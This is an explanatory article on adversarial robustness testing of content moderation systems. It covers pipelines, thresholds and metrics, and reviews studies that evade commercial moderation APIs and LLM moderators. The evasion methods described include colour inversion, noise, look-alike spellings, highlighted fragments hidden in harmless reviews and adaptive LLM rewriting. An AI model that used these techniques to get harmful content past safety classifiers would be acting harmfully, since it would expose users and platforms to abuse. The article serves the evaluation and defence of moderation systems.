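# Adversarial robustness testing of deployed content moderation systems

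## What is a deployed moderation system, and what does testing its robustness mean?

Content moderation means deciding which posts, images, videos and messages an online service will carry, and removing or hiding the rest. People cannot review everything on a large service, so operators rely on moderation classifiers, which are models that label an item as allowed or violating, or score how likely it is to break a particular rule. Some users who want to post forbidden material learn to alter it, for example by respelling words or changing the colours of a picture, until the classifier passes it but other people can still understand it. The altered item is called an adversarial input. Adversarial robustness testing means making such inputs under controlled conditions and measuring how often they get through.

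A deployed moderation system is one in actual use. Its classifier is only one part of a moderation pipeline, which runs from automated screening through user reports and human review to removal and account penalties. It is easy to mistake a test of one part for a test of the whole pipeline.

### One post on its way through the pipeline

*Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, gives the fullest public account of the chain. Ofcom spent two years in discussion with six services for the report, including Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and Bumble. The account is a simplified composite, so it may not match any single service exactly.

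Suppose a user uploads a picture with an abusive caption. Automated systems compare the upload with databases of known violating items and block it if it is a copy. This step matters most for illegal material such as child sexual abuse imagery, for which companies share databases. Facebook's and Instagram's systems also act on content that is very close to a known violation, according to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022).

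The picture in this example is new and matches nothing, so the service publishes it, typically within seconds. A classifier scores it shortly before or after publication, but the score doesn't trigger any action by itself. At Meta, one model predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech, and a separate enforcement system determines whether to delete the post, demote it (show it less often) or send it to a human reviewer.

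The system chooses an action by comparing the score with set thresholds. In an example from *The full pipeline*, a product documentation page by the moderation software vendor Checkstep, the system removes content automatically above 95% confidence, sends it to human review from 50% to 95%, and publishes it as normal below 50%. Checkstep presents these thresholds as a starting point that customers change for each policy. A child-safety rule might trigger automatic removal at 60%, while a spam rule might flag nothing below 80%.

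If the picture scores 70% under the example settings, it joins a queue for human review, and on many services it stays visible while it waits. Facebook and Instagram rank queued items by how likely they are to break the rules, how fast they are spreading and how severe the harm could be, rather than by order of arrival. If a moderator confirms a violation, the service removes the picture and may also suspend the uploader or block new posts for a time. The uploader can usually appeal.

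At a score of 30%, no moderator would see the picture unless somebody reported it. User reports are the other way into the queue, and they catch things that automated screening misses. In *EvoHarmBench*, Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) assembled 5,002 Chinese texts that users of shopping, social media and local-service platforms had reported after the platforms' moderation missed them. That collection leaves out whatever nobody reported, and Ofcom points out that such items may never reach a moderator. A report doesn't guarantee human review either, since Meta's technology settles some reports automatically.

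Some services depart from this outline. A few, such as the children's app Lego Life, have people check everything before publication. Private messaging services rely more on filters and on action against accounts. The division of work between people and machines is also changing. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta announces a phased shift to "AI-first enforcement", in which user reports and appeals continue and people still make the hardest decisions, including the final decisions on appeals against disabled accounts.

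### What a threshold trades away

A classifier gives each item *x* a score *s(x)*, and the service blocks *x* whenever *s(x) ≥ t*, where *t* is the threshold. A violating item can score below *t* and stay up (a false negative, or missed violation), and a harmless item can score at or above *t* and be blocked (a false positive, or wrongful block). Raising *t* produces fewer wrongful blocks but more missed violations, and lowering it does the reverse, so an operator needs a better classifier to reduce both at once.

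Because violations are rare, a classifier that blocks only a small share of harmless posts can still be wrong about most of what it blocks. In a hypothetical set of a million posts, 1,000 break a rule. At a low threshold, the classifier blocks 900 of these violations and one in every thousand harmless posts, or 999, so more than half of the posts it blocks are harmless. At a higher threshold, it might block 700 of the violations and only one in ten thousand harmless posts. Wrongful blocks then drop to about 100, but missed violations rise from 100 to 300.

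Operators make this choice openly. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company would require much higher confidence before its filters removed content and would wait for user reports before acting on less severe violations. He called this "a tradeoff" and accepted that Meta would catch less bad content. Yelp (2024), the business-review site, reduces the same tradeoff for video by keeping its classifier sensitive and having people check what it flags, which takes staff time.

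Meta now publishes one number for mistaken enforcement and another for missed violations, though neither measures resistance to evasion. Meta's *Precision* (2025) defines precision as the share of items Meta acted on that did break the rules, which Meta estimates by relabelling a sample of those items. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so roughly one action in eleven on Facebook was a mistake. Because the sample contains only content that Meta acted on, precision doesn't measure what Meta missed.

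Prevalence, the share of content views that are of violating material, includes violations the moderation system missed. For adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook, it was 0.07% to 0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. The figure combines all the reasons a violation might be visible, such as a classifier failing to detect it or a slow review queue, and it can change even when what users post does not. When prevalence rose in several categories in late 2025, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributed the rise largely to new reviewer training, which had changed how people labelled the samples.

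Somebody trying to evade moderation only has to alter a post enough to bring its score below a threshold, even if the post still looks suspicious. The threshold that matters depends on the pipeline. With Checkstep's example bands, an alteration that lowers a score from 97% to 80% prevents automatic removal but sends the post to a human reviewer, who can probably still read it. The same alteration would succeed outright on a service that removes posts scoring 95% or higher and reviews nothing below that.

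### Three ways to miss a violation

Some misses are ordinary misclassification, where the model mislabels a post even though the post is undisguised and in plain language that the model handles well. Harassment is a common case, because whether a remark is harassment often depends on context outside the post.

Other misses occur because the model was trained on too little of a dialect, slang or language, even though the writer isn't disguising anything. Meta says its earlier systems covered around 80 languages and its newer ones cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, along with regional code words and emoji meanings. The company doesn't give error rates by language.

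Robustness testing concerns failures caused by deliberately altered inputs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes evasion attacks as changes to a deployed model's inputs that alter its predictions while keeping the items similar to the originals. An operator can estimate other kinds of failure by sampling ordinary traffic and checking the labels. Sampling works less well for evasion because evaders choose their inputs, and choose new ones once the operator fixes a weakness. Google's *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI* similarly distinguishes standard evaluation sets, which resemble the inputs a product will ordinarily receive, from adversarial sets, which concentrate on inputs likely to make it fail. The guide was written for models that generate content, but the distinction also applies to classifiers.

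The categories can overlap. A code word may start as a community's slang and become a disguise once its users notice that it gets past the filter, and a model that misses the word may never have learned it. Testers can still isolate the effect of alteration by starting from items that the system catches. *Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026) submitted unaltered images to a commercial moderation service, then altered only those that the service flagged. If an altered copy passed, the alteration was the likely reason. The share of altered copies that pass is the attack success rate. This selection was also meant to avoid relying on the labels in existing datasets, which contain mistakes and do not always agree with a provider's own policy. The method leaves out violations that the service misses even when they are unaltered, so a service with poor ordinary accuracy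 could still look robust.

### What the tester can see

NIST sorts attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything, including the training data and architecture. Few real evaders know this much, but NIST studies the case because it shows how a system holds up against the worst possible adversary. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the internals and can only submit inputs and read outputs. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as a model's architecture but not its parameters.

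Black-box tests differ in how much the system's output reveals. If a system returns scores, a tester who alters a post and sees its score fall from 0.97 to 0.70 learns that the change helped, even though the post is still blocked. If the system returns only a verdict, the tester sees the post blocked both times and can't tell that the change helped. Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026), in *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, model their attacker as someone with an ordinary account who sees whether a post passes and, on some systems, a confidence score.

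An outside tester of a public service usually cannot tell what the classifier decided. A post that is still up after an hour may have passed the classifier, or it may be waiting for review, or the service may have demoted it without telling anyone. If the post disappears, a user's report may be the cause.

### What the tester attacks

The simplest target is a local model, which the tester runs on their own machine. It may be a publicly released model or, if the tester works for the operator, a copy of the production classifier. The tester can use white-box methods, queries cost little, and no test material reaches the public. The result applies to that model at the threshold the tester has set.

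A moderation API is a classifier that a company offers as a service, returning labels or scores for the content customers send. Testers can normally use only black-box methods, and the outputs differ between providers. Alecci and colleagues tested three image services. OpenAI's omni-moderation returns an overall flag with category labels and scores, Amazon Rekognition returns whichever labels apply with a confidence for each, and Google Cloud SafeSearch rates five categories on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Amazon and Google give no overall yes or no, so the researchers had to set their own cut-offs. They counted an image as unsafe if Amazon returned any label, or if Google rated a relevant category "likely" or higher. A business that acted only on "very likely" would have a more permissive filter using the same classifier.

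A live platform is a service in public use, where submitted content can reach real users, reviewers and enforcement systems. It is the only setting in which a test exercises the full pipeline, and also the only one in which the test material can hurt people who never agreed to take part.

Tests of a moderation API can overstate or understate how easy it is to evade moderation on a platform. Evasion may be harder on a platform because database matching, human review and user reports can catch what the classifier passes, as happened with all 5,002 texts that Jian and colleagues collected. Account penalties also limit the number of attempts. Alecci and colleagues sent about 600,000 queries to the APIs, but an ordinary user who posted flagged images at anything like that rate could expect to lose the account. Evasion is easier than the API figure suggests if the platform requires more confidence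 before it acts than the API's testers assumed, or leaves minor violations alone until somebody complains. The platform may also run its own classifier, which may share none of the API's weaknesses.

Testing a moderation API comes closest to testing a whole service when the service has little other moderation in place. Alecci and colleagues note that omni-moderation is free under OpenAI's current usage limits, which makes it attractive to small developers with no moderation infrastructure. A small forum that publishes whatever the API passes has no other check to catch the API's mistakes.

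### Fixed and adaptive tests

A fixed test set gives every system the same items once, so anyone can repeat the test and compare scores between systems. But it only tests whether a system recognises disguises that somebody has already collected, and evaders also use new ones. When a platform blocks a post, the user learns that this version failed and can try another.

An adaptive test reproduces that cycle. The tester alters an item, submits it, reads the verdict and revises. Jian and colleagues automated this with language models that rewrote groups of similar texts over twelve rounds, keeping a new rewriting strategy only if it scored better than the last. They tested the rewrites against seven large language models acting as moderators, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On average, 80.3% of the final rewrites (range 73.0% to 88.8%) passed moderation and, as judged by another language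 model, still conveyed the harmful meaning.

The tests targeted models with no platform around them. The 80.3% is also a share of every text in the collection, so it may include texts that the moderator would have passed before any adaptation. A second result is more relevant to the weakness of fixed data. The researchers trained three smaller models on real moderation data from platforms and ran the adaptive test on each model before and after training. The success rate fell from 92.2% to 89.1% for one model and rose slightly for the other two, so training on past violations gave almost no protection against a tester who kept revising.

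"Adaptive" has a second meaning in the security literature. NIST, for example, uses "adaptive attack" to mean one designed with knowledge of the defences in place. A tester can revise after every verdict without knowing anything about the defences, and most evaders on a public service presumably work that way.

Adaptive tests also have a weakness, because their results depend on the tester as well as the system. Jian and colleagues found that the strength of their attack varied with the language model used for rewriting. An unskilled or impatient tester will therefore judge some systems robust that a better tester would break. The same caution applies to a simulated attack search, in which an automated loop revises inputs against a substitute for the live service. Success rates from adaptive tests are comparable only when the attacker and the number of attempts are the same, so fixed test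 sets are still useful to operators, at least for checking that an update has not reintroduced an old vulnerability.

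## How are adversarial test inputs made, and how is a failure counted?

Every adversarial test needs altered items and a correct verdict for each one. Testers can write the items by hand, apply a fixed list of alterations to material that already breaks a rule, or let a program search for changes that flip the classifier's verdict. With any of these methods, when the classifier allows an altered item, the alteration may have fooled it or may have made the item harmless, in which case the classifier was right.

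### Tests written by hand

A functional test checks one specific ability, such as recognising a threat or a misspelt insult, with a small group of items written for that purpose. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built 29 such tests for English hate speech in *HateCheck*. They drew up 59 candidate abilities from earlier research and from interviews with 21 staff at 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. They then dropped those that depended on images, conversation or other languages, and those where people disagree about what is hateful, such as jokes.

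Eighteen of the 29 tests contain hateful items, and five of those use altered spellings such as swapped or missing letters. The other 11 contain harmless items that share words with hateful ones, such as a sentence that quotes an insult in order to condemn it. Five annotators from a trained group of ten checked each item. If fewer than four of the five agreed with the intended label, the researchers removed the item and everything else built from the same template, leaving 3,728 items.

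Because each test isolates one ability, an operator can see from a poor score what to look at. In December 2020, Perspective, a toxicity-scoring API from Google's Jigsaw unit, caught 98.6% of the items that openly express hatred of a group but only 68.2% of the items with digits or symbols in place of letters. Röttger and colleagues warn that a good score shows only the absence of a particular weakness, and that researchers who read it as general strength are misusing the suite.

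Hand-written tests also transfer poorly between languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages with up to 27 tests each, and its spelling tests had to be reworked for Arabic and Mandarin, which do not use the Latin alphabet.

### Metamorphic tests

In a metamorphic test, the tester takes an item, changes it in a way that should not affect the verdict, and compares the system's verdicts on the two versions. Software engineers use the technique for programs whose correct output is hard to know in advance.

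Suppose a forum bans advertisements for turnips, and its classifier blocks the post "Fresh turnips, half price, message me today." The tester adds an unrelated sentence to the start, "It was windy on the beach this morning," and resubmits the post. It still advertises turnips, so the classifier should still block it. If the classifier lets it through, the tester has found an error without anyone having to label the second post. For a classifier *f* and an alteration *T*, the tester expects *f(T(x)) = f(x)* and records a failure for every item *x* where the two verdicts differ.

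The verdict should stay the same only if the alteration doesn't change anything the verdict depends on. If the tester had replaced "half price" with "not for sale", the classifier would have been right to change its verdict. The verdicts can also differ because the first one was wrong. If the classifier wrongly blocks "I boiled turnips for dinner" and then allows the same sentence with a remark about the weather added, a careless tester will record an evasion even though the second verdict is correct.

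*MTTM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) bases its alterations on disguises that users already applied to toxic messages. Three annotators read 2,000 messages from existing collections of English tweets, English text-message spam, comments on the Chinese shopping site Taobao and abusive Chinese posts. They labelled 1,476 messages as toxic and 121 of those as deliberately disguised. The researchers sorted the disguises into 11 kinds. Six change characters, such as by swapping in a similar-looking letter, four change words, and one surrounds the message with harmless text. The most common was replacing a word with one that sounds the same, which accounted for 36% of the disguised messages. A program then applied each kind of disguise to English and Chinese material.

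Starting from real posts makes the alterations plausible, but the sample is incomplete. *TaeBench* (Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues, 2024), which uses the same tweet collection, explains that the collection's compilers found the tweets by searching for hate keywords. That search would have missed any tweet in which the writer had disguised every keyword.

Wang and colleagues tested three commercial products: Google's Perspective, Baidu AI Cloud and Huawei Cloud. They first discarded every item that a product allowed through in its original form, then altered the rest and reported an error-finding rate, the share of altered items that the product allowed through. The highest rates across all disguises and types of content were 83.9% for Google, 51% for Baidu (52.2% in the detailed results) and 82.5% for Huawei. Other rates varied widely. Google's lowest was 8.3%, and Baidu's was 0%, for inserted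 symbols, probably because its software strips unusual characters before classifying. Merging neighbouring letters into a single look-alike character worked on none of the products.

### Fixed transformations of images

*An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023), the OASIS study, applies the same approach to toxic text that users post as an image, such as a screenshot. The researchers collected 5,000 images from Twitter, Instagram and the Chinese platforms Sina Weibo and Baidu Tieba, and annotators found 240 that users had deliberately altered to evade moderation. The researchers derived 21 transformations from these 240 images. Some change the lettering, some rearrange the text on the page, and others alter the whole picture by blurring, rotating or scribbling on it. The program applies each transformation the same way to every item.

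The researchers ran the transformed images through products from Google, Microsoft, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent in March 2023, and error-finding rates reached 100% for each company. The products detected an average of 97.8% of a separate set of 150 toxic images from the internet, so the failures don't simply reflect poor detection in general.

A maximum of 100% is a poor measure of how often evaders succeed, because some transformations are much more common than others. Scribbling appeared in 46% of the altered images in the pilot sample, but Google's product passed only 6% of scribbled images containing abusive text. Seven of the 21 transformations appeared in about one image each, and some of those had very high pass rates. Google's average pass rate on abusive text is about 56% if all 21 transformations count equally, but about 35% if they are weighted by their frequency in the pilot sample.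 Even the lower figure may not apply to evaders in general, because the researchers could only collect images that the platforms had not removed.

### Automated word substitution

A program can also look for the alteration that works against a particular classifier. TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, became a standard example. It needs no access to the model's internals, but it does need a score as well as a verdict. It first measures how much each word matters by deleting the word and seeing how far the score falls:

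*importance of word w = s(x) − s(x without w)*

It then works through the words from the most important down, replacing each with a near-synonym of the same part of speech. It uses only replacements that keep the sentence above a minimum similarity to the original, and it stops when the verdict changes.

Jin and colleagues tested TextFooler on film and business reviews, news articles, and pairs of sentences where the model had to decide whether one followed from the other. On short reviews of films, TextFooler cut the accuracy of BERT, then a leading language model, from 86.0% to 11.5% while changing about one word in six. It needed 166 queries per review on average, and over 1,100 for longer reviews.

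None of these tasks is moderation, and it isn't obvious that the methods transfer to it. Wang and colleagues argue that synonym swapping suits moderation poorly, because most of the altered texts still contain toxic words. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless adapted TextFooler and five other attack algorithms to make toxic text look harmless. They ran 25 versions of these algorithms against three models of their own and produced 936,742 successful inputs. This kind of search can find weaknesses that no pilot study would suggest, but it takes many more queries than a fixed alteration and relies more on an automatic check that the text has kept its meaning.

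### Counting successes

Written as a formula, the attack success rate is:

*attack success rate = eligible items that pass after alteration ÷ eligible items altered*

The failure rate depends on which items count as eligible. Suppose a tester has *N* violating items, the system flags *F* of them before alteration, and *E* of those *F* pass afterwards. Counting only the flagged items, as Alecci and colleagues did, gives *E/F*. Counting all violating items gives the share that passes after alteration, *(N − F + E)/N*, if the items the system missed at first still pass.

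The two can give opposite impressions, as the highest MTTM results for Google and Baidu show. The last column is an estimate that assumes one altered copy of each flagged item.

| Product and content | Violating items | Flagged before alteration | Success rate among flagged items | Share of all violating items that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Perspective, abuse | 1,633 | 1,306 | 83.9% | about 87% |
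| Baidu, spam | 1,000 | 280 | 52.2% | about 87% |

Baidu's spam filter looks much more robust than Google's abuse filter when only flagged items are counted. The two perform about the same when all violating items are counted, because Baidu's filter had missed 720 of the 1,000 spam messages before anyone altered them. A forum owner deciding whether to rely on either filter needs both figures.

Studies also report the same result using different measures. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, distinguish the attack success rate from after-attack accuracy, the share of all items that a model still classifies correctly. TextFooler's 11.5% on film reviews is an after-attack accuracy. The model classified 86.0% of the reviews correctly before the attack, so the attack succeeded on (86.0 − 11.5)/86.0, or 86.6%, of the reviews the model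 had originally classified correctly.

The failure rate also depends on which inputs are eligible and how attempts are counted. Zhu and colleagues included only inputs that had already fooled one of their own models, whether or not the system under test would have flagged the original, so their rates measure how well a preselected set of attacks transfers. MTTM and OASIS score each alteration separately, but a persistent user needs only one version of a post to pass. If each version passed independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* versions passes would be *1 − (1 − p)^k*, which is 91% when *p* is 20% and *k* is 11. Real attempts aren't independent, because a post that is hard to disguise in one way tends to be hard to disguise in others, so the true figure would be lower, though still well above 20%.

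### Did the violation survive?

All of these rates are based on the assumption that a person would still recognise the altered item as a violation. An evasive post that nobody can understand is useless to its author, so counting it as a success overstates the system's weakness. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) calls an altered text valid if people still give it the original label. Testers check this by asking people, limiting how much an item may change, or using another model.

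Asking people gives the most direct evidence, but the answer depends on the question. Jin and colleagues asked judges whether altered sentences were similar to the originals, and the film reviews scored 0.91 out of 1. Morris and colleagues objected that sentences with different meanings can seem similar if they differ by only a few words. They asked instead whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's output averaged 3.28, below their minimum of 4. Testers of a moderation system can ask the more specific question of whether the altered item still breaks the rule, since a threat can survive heavy rewording but be removed by a single "not".

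Average ratings can also hide the cases that matter most. For MTTM, two annotators rated 1,100 altered sentences, which averaged 4.51 out of 5 for toxicity and 4.12 for realism. For OASIS, 20 crowd workers rated 210 images, which averaged 4.46 and 4.05. These scores are good, but they combine every kind of alteration. In MTTM, shortening words to their initials produced the highest error-finding rates for all three companies. It is also one of the alterations most likely to lose the meaning, since a reader who doesn't know the abbreviation sees only a letter or two. The averages don't show whether those sentences were still toxic. Mirrored text in OASIS may also lose its meaning. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people find it hard to read and may have to flip the image back with editing software, so whether the violation survives depends on how much effort viewers will make.

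**A similarity limit** takes less work to apply, because a program can check every candidate during a search. For text, the program typically converts the original and altered sentences into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and rejects the candidate if the lists are too far apart. The measured success rate can depend heavily on where the tester sets the limit. Morris and colleagues tightened the limits in an attack called TextFooler until people agreed, on average, that the altered text kept its meaning, and they added a grammar check. With both changes, the attack's success rate on five datasets fell from 85–95% to 5–15%.

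Loose limits can also make one attack look better than another. TextFooler's published success rates were higher than those of an earlier attack, GeneticAttack. But when Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same limits, GeneticAttack had the higher success rate, at 12.0% against TextFooler's 10.6% under the strict limits.

A common measure for images is MS-SSIM (multi-scale structural similarity), which compares brightness, contrast and structure in matching regions of two pictures at several resolutions. It works well for faint changes spread across a picture, but poorly for many of the alterations in OASIS. A rotated image scores low because it differs from the original almost everywhere, even though a person can read it by turning the phone. A small blot over the one word that made a picture abusive removes the violation, but the score stays high because the rest of the picture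 is unchanged.

**An automatic judge** is a model that decides whether the altered item still breaks the rule. It can process far more items than people can, and Jian and colleagues used one to check their rewrites. In the largest published check of such filtering, Zhu and colleagues filtered their 936,742 machine-made inputs in four steps and had people rate a sample of 200 after each.

| Step | Inputs remaining | Share of original | Toxic, according to people |
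|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output | 936,742 | 100% | 88.5% |
| Remove duplicates | 475,248 | 50.7% | 88.8% |
| Check grammar | 425,048 | 45.4% | 88.7% |
| Remove unnatural text | 401,782 | 42.9% | 88.0% |
| Keep only text judged toxic | 264,672 | 28.3% | 94.2% |

Just over a quarter of the inputs survived. About half were duplicates, so removal does not mean that an input was invalid. People found that roughly one in nine of the raw inputs was no longer toxic, which is enough to distort a comparison between systems but not enough to make the whole collection worthless.

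The last step also discarded many valid inputs. It kept an input only if two models both judged it toxic, and one of them, a prompted language model, was only 76% accurate. The step removed 34% of the inputs that reached it, although people had rated only 12% of a sample as harmless. Together with the share of toxic inputs among those kept, these figures imply that roughly three in four of the rejected inputs were still toxic, though the samples are small. Such errors are unlikely to be random, because the judge is itself a toxicity classifier and may fail on the same disguises as the system under test. A strict judge of this kind will tend to discard the most effective attacks and make the system look safer than it is.

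Researchers also disagree about whether an altered item should look natural. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* treats a text as natural if readers don't suspect that a computer has altered it. Zhu and colleagues made naturalness a condition of success, arguing that a language model can easily detect unnatural text. Morris and colleagues point out that the requirement depends on the setting. People who download a pirated document, for example, may know that somebody has tampered with it and not mind. Moderation is often similar. In the MTTM pilot study, users had posted 121 messages that annotators could see were disguised. Filtering test inputs for naturalness may therefore remove the disguises that a moderation system has to deal with.

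### Why harmless items belong in the test

A classifier that blocks everything is useless, but it has an attack success rate of zero on a test made up entirely of violating items. Testers should therefore also include benign controls, which are harmless items the system ought to pass, and report how many of them it blocks.

HateCheck shows that a filter can look excellent when tested only on hateful items, or only on harmless controls, yet do badly on the other kind. Perspective classified 89.5% of the hateful items correctly but only 48.2% of the harmless ones. It wrongly flagged more than four in five of the posts that quoted hate speech in order to condemn it. SiftNinja, a commercial filter from Two Hat, had the opposite fault, classifying only 9.0% of the hateful items correctly but 86.6% of the harmless ones.

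Zhu and colleagues also altered the controls, running the same attack algorithms on harmless comments to search for changes that made a model call a comment toxic while people still found it harmless. The table gives their results for comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. Balanced accuracy, calculated here from their figures, is the average of the share of toxic comments blocked and the share of harmless comments passed.

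| System | Toxic items passed | Harmless items blocked | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo Guardrails with GPT-3.5-turbo | 8.9% | 60.3% | 65.4% |
| OpenAI text-moderation-007 | 21.7% | 33.4% | 72.5% |
| detoxify | 36.2% | 81.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama Guard | 77.2% | 3.5% | 59.6% |
| A filter that blocks everything | 0% | 100% | 50% |

NeMo Guardrails is by far the most robust of the four real systems when measured only by attack success rate. But it also blocks most of the harmless items, and OpenAI's classifier does better than it when both missed attacks and false alarms are counted. These systems are now old. The harmless items were chosen to be difficult, so the false-alarm rates are far higher than ordinary posts would produce.

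Altered controls are harmless posts changed in the same way as the violating ones, and they can reveal that a filter is blocking the alteration itself, a fault that ordinary controls miss. A filter could get a perfect score against look-alike letters by blocking every post that mixes alphabets, but it would also block harmless English posts that contain a Greek symbol. The error-finding rates in MTTM and OASIS come from violating material only, so they don't show whether a product recognises a disguised insult or blocks anything with odd characters or scribbles. On the kite club's forum, the matching control is "I boiled turnips for dinner" with the sentence about the wind in front of it. If the classifier allows the dinner post on its own but blocks the longer version, it is reacting to the alteration and not to an advertisement.

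## What have tests of commercial moderation APIs found?

In February 2017, soon after Google's Jigsaw unit launched Perspective, *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) reported that small spelling changes cut Perspective's toxicity scores for nine abusive phrases from 79–91% to 2–20%. Negated and apparently harmless versions of the same phrases still scored 65–84%. The later evasion tests described here got violating material past every commercial service tested, as the MTTM and OASIS studies had. Their success rates range from under 1% to 100%, and much of that variation comes from differences in how the material was altered and how successes were counted.

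### Seven simple changes to a picture

In a July 2026 study of OpenAI's, Amazon's and Google's image moderation services, Alecci and colleagues asked whether services built on large general-purpose models are harder to evade than older classifiers trained for one task. OpenAI says it built omni-moderation on GPT-4o, one of its general-purpose models. Amazon and Google disclose too little about their designs to tell which kind their services are, so the study can compare the three products but not the two kinds of system.

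The researchers chose seven changes that ordinary image software can make and that require no knowledge of the target. Three are fixed: converting the picture to greyscale, inverting its colours like a photographic negative, and swapping its red, green and blue channels. The other four have an adjustable strength. Two blur the picture and two add random noise, one by turning scattered pixels black or white ("salt and pepper" noise).

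All three services received the same 1,000 pornographic images. The success rates below are shares of the images that each service had flagged before alteration.

| Fixed change | Amazon | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 1.77% | 1.12% | 4.17% |
| Colour inversion | 43.97% | 6.29% | 8.11% |
| Channel swap | 3.12% | 0.81% | 1.32% |

Most of these rates are low, and a user who relied on greyscale would nearly always fail. The exception is Amazon's result for inversion, which a lenient cut-off can't explain. Any label counted as a block, so inversion must have removed every label from 44% of the images Amazon had flagged. A customer who ignored Amazon's low-confidence labels would have let through at least as many images. Viewers can also easily restore the original by inverting the colours again.

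### The same result with two denominators

Google and OpenAI flagged different numbers of images before inversion. The rates in that table, 6.29% for Google and 8.11% for OpenAI, suggest similar resistance to inversion but don't account for this difference. The next table starts from the study's baseline counts and assumes that every image a service originally missed still passes after inversion.

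| Service | Flagged before inversion | Missed before inversion | Flagged, then passed when inverted | Total passing, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 985 | 15 | 62 | 77 |
| OpenAI | 912 | 88 | 74 | 162 |
| Amazon | 962 | 38 | 423 | 461 |

OpenAI's service missed 74 (8.11%) of the 912 images it had previously flagged once they were inverted. Adding the 88 it missed earlier brings the total to 162. The gap between OpenAI and Google is 1.8 percentage points among previously flagged images, but 8.5 points among all 1,000. A site using OpenAI's service would therefore let through about twice as many inverted images as a site using Google's.

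Inversion did not cause most of that wider gap, because OpenAI's service had already missed 73 more images than Google's. Some of the 88 may not be mistakes, because the dataset's labels are unreliable, which is why Alecci and colleagues excluded such images.

### With and without a limit on damage

To limit how much blur and noise altered each image, the researchers used the strongest tested level of each kind of change that kept the image's MS-SSIM similarity to the original (1 for identical images) above a chosen threshold.

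With the limit at 0.6, salt-and-pepper noise got 45.5% of flagged images past Amazon, 31.7% past Google and 30.4% past OpenAI. Google's rate was five times its rate for inversion. Rates rose as the limit loosened. The researchers used MS-SSIM scores in place of human judges. The metric suits evenly spread noise fairly well, and they describe the altered images as recognisable, but the share that people would still call pornographic at 0.6 is unknown.

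The same study's results look far more alarming when a flagged image counts as evading moderation if it passed at any of the strengths tried, with no similarity limit. By that measure, OpenAI's verdict changed for 86.0% of the images it had flagged with one kind of blur, 89.1% with the other, 99.6% with salt-and-pepper noise and 100% with the other kind of noise.

These figures are weak evidence of evasion. Strong enough noise turns a picture into static, which a classifier is right to pass. The measure also counts an attack as successful if any one of several tries on an image passes. Of the 912 images OpenAI flagged, about 277 passed with salt-and-pepper noise under the 0.6 limit, and about 908 passed at some strength when there was no limit. Nobody checked how many of the about 631 images that passed only without the limit still showed anything a moderator would want to remove.

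The minimum noise strength needed for an image to pass is somewhat more informative. For both kinds of noise, the median was around 40% of the strongest setting tested. Many verdicts therefore changed well below that setting, although the researchers chose it.

### Which harms are easiest to disguise?

Alecci and colleagues compared all three services only on pornography because of the cost. For other material, they tested only OpenAI's service, which is free. They used UnsafeBench, a collection of safe and unsafe images sorted by type of harm, and Hateful Memes, a set of pictures with captions.

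| Fixed change | Pornography (912 flagged) | UnsafeBench (704 flagged) | Hateful Memes (1,337 flagged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 4.17% | 16.34% | 13.61% |
| Colour inversion | 8.11% | 34.66% | 21.47% |
| Channel swap | 1.32% | 16.90% | 14.14% |

OpenAI's service was therefore several times easier to evade on this more varied material, and a test on pornography alone would have greatly overstated its robustness. The researchers used only the sexual, violent and self-harm images in UnsafeBench because the service doesn't claim to detect the other types in pictures. Averaged over all the changes, self-harm images passed most often at every similarity limit. At most limits, sexual images came next and violent images passed least often. Self-harm might also be the category that matters most to a service for teenagers.

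The meme results need more caution because OpenAI documents its hate and harassment categories as text-only, and the researchers submitted each meme as an image without a transcript. The service flagged only 11.5% of the memes, presumably for violence, sexual content or self-harm. The success rates therefore show that altering a meme can remove a flag, but they provide very little evidence of how well the service detects disguised hatred.

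### Text that people see and models miss

Text moderation models have a different weakness: they process text as a sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), without the layout and emphasis that people also notice. Yang and colleagues exploited this by spreading pieces of a short hostile sentence through a harmless review and marking them visually, for example with bold type or highlighting. Readers pick out the marked pieces and join them up, while a model processes them as a few scattered tokens in a friendly paragraph.

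Unlike Alecci and colleagues, the researchers first checked that people could still read the message. They combined different layouts, fragment sizes and styles into 108 versions, and 120 people compared pairs and chose the version that made the hostile text easier to recognise. Another 250 people then looked at the best 21 and typed out any harmful words they found. The researchers kept ten versions that at least 80% of participants recognised, and 92% recognised the best one.

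The participants knew they were looking for harmful language, so the 92% figure is probably higher than it would be among people scrolling through a feed. But they weren't just answering yes to everything, since other participants who saw only harmless texts reported harm in about 3% of cases.

The researchers ran their main test on ten systems, five of them commercial moderation services. The table gives the lowest and highest detection rates across five types of harm, with one attempt per sentence using the best version.

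| Service | Detected before alteration | Detected after alteration |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 77.5–97.2% | 0–2.9% |
| Amazon Comprehend | 78.3–97.2% | 0–4.6% |
| Perspective | 61.6–94.4% | 0.9–5.9% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 60.9–88.6% | 11.6–16.7% |
| Enkrypt AI | 65.2–97.2% | 0% |

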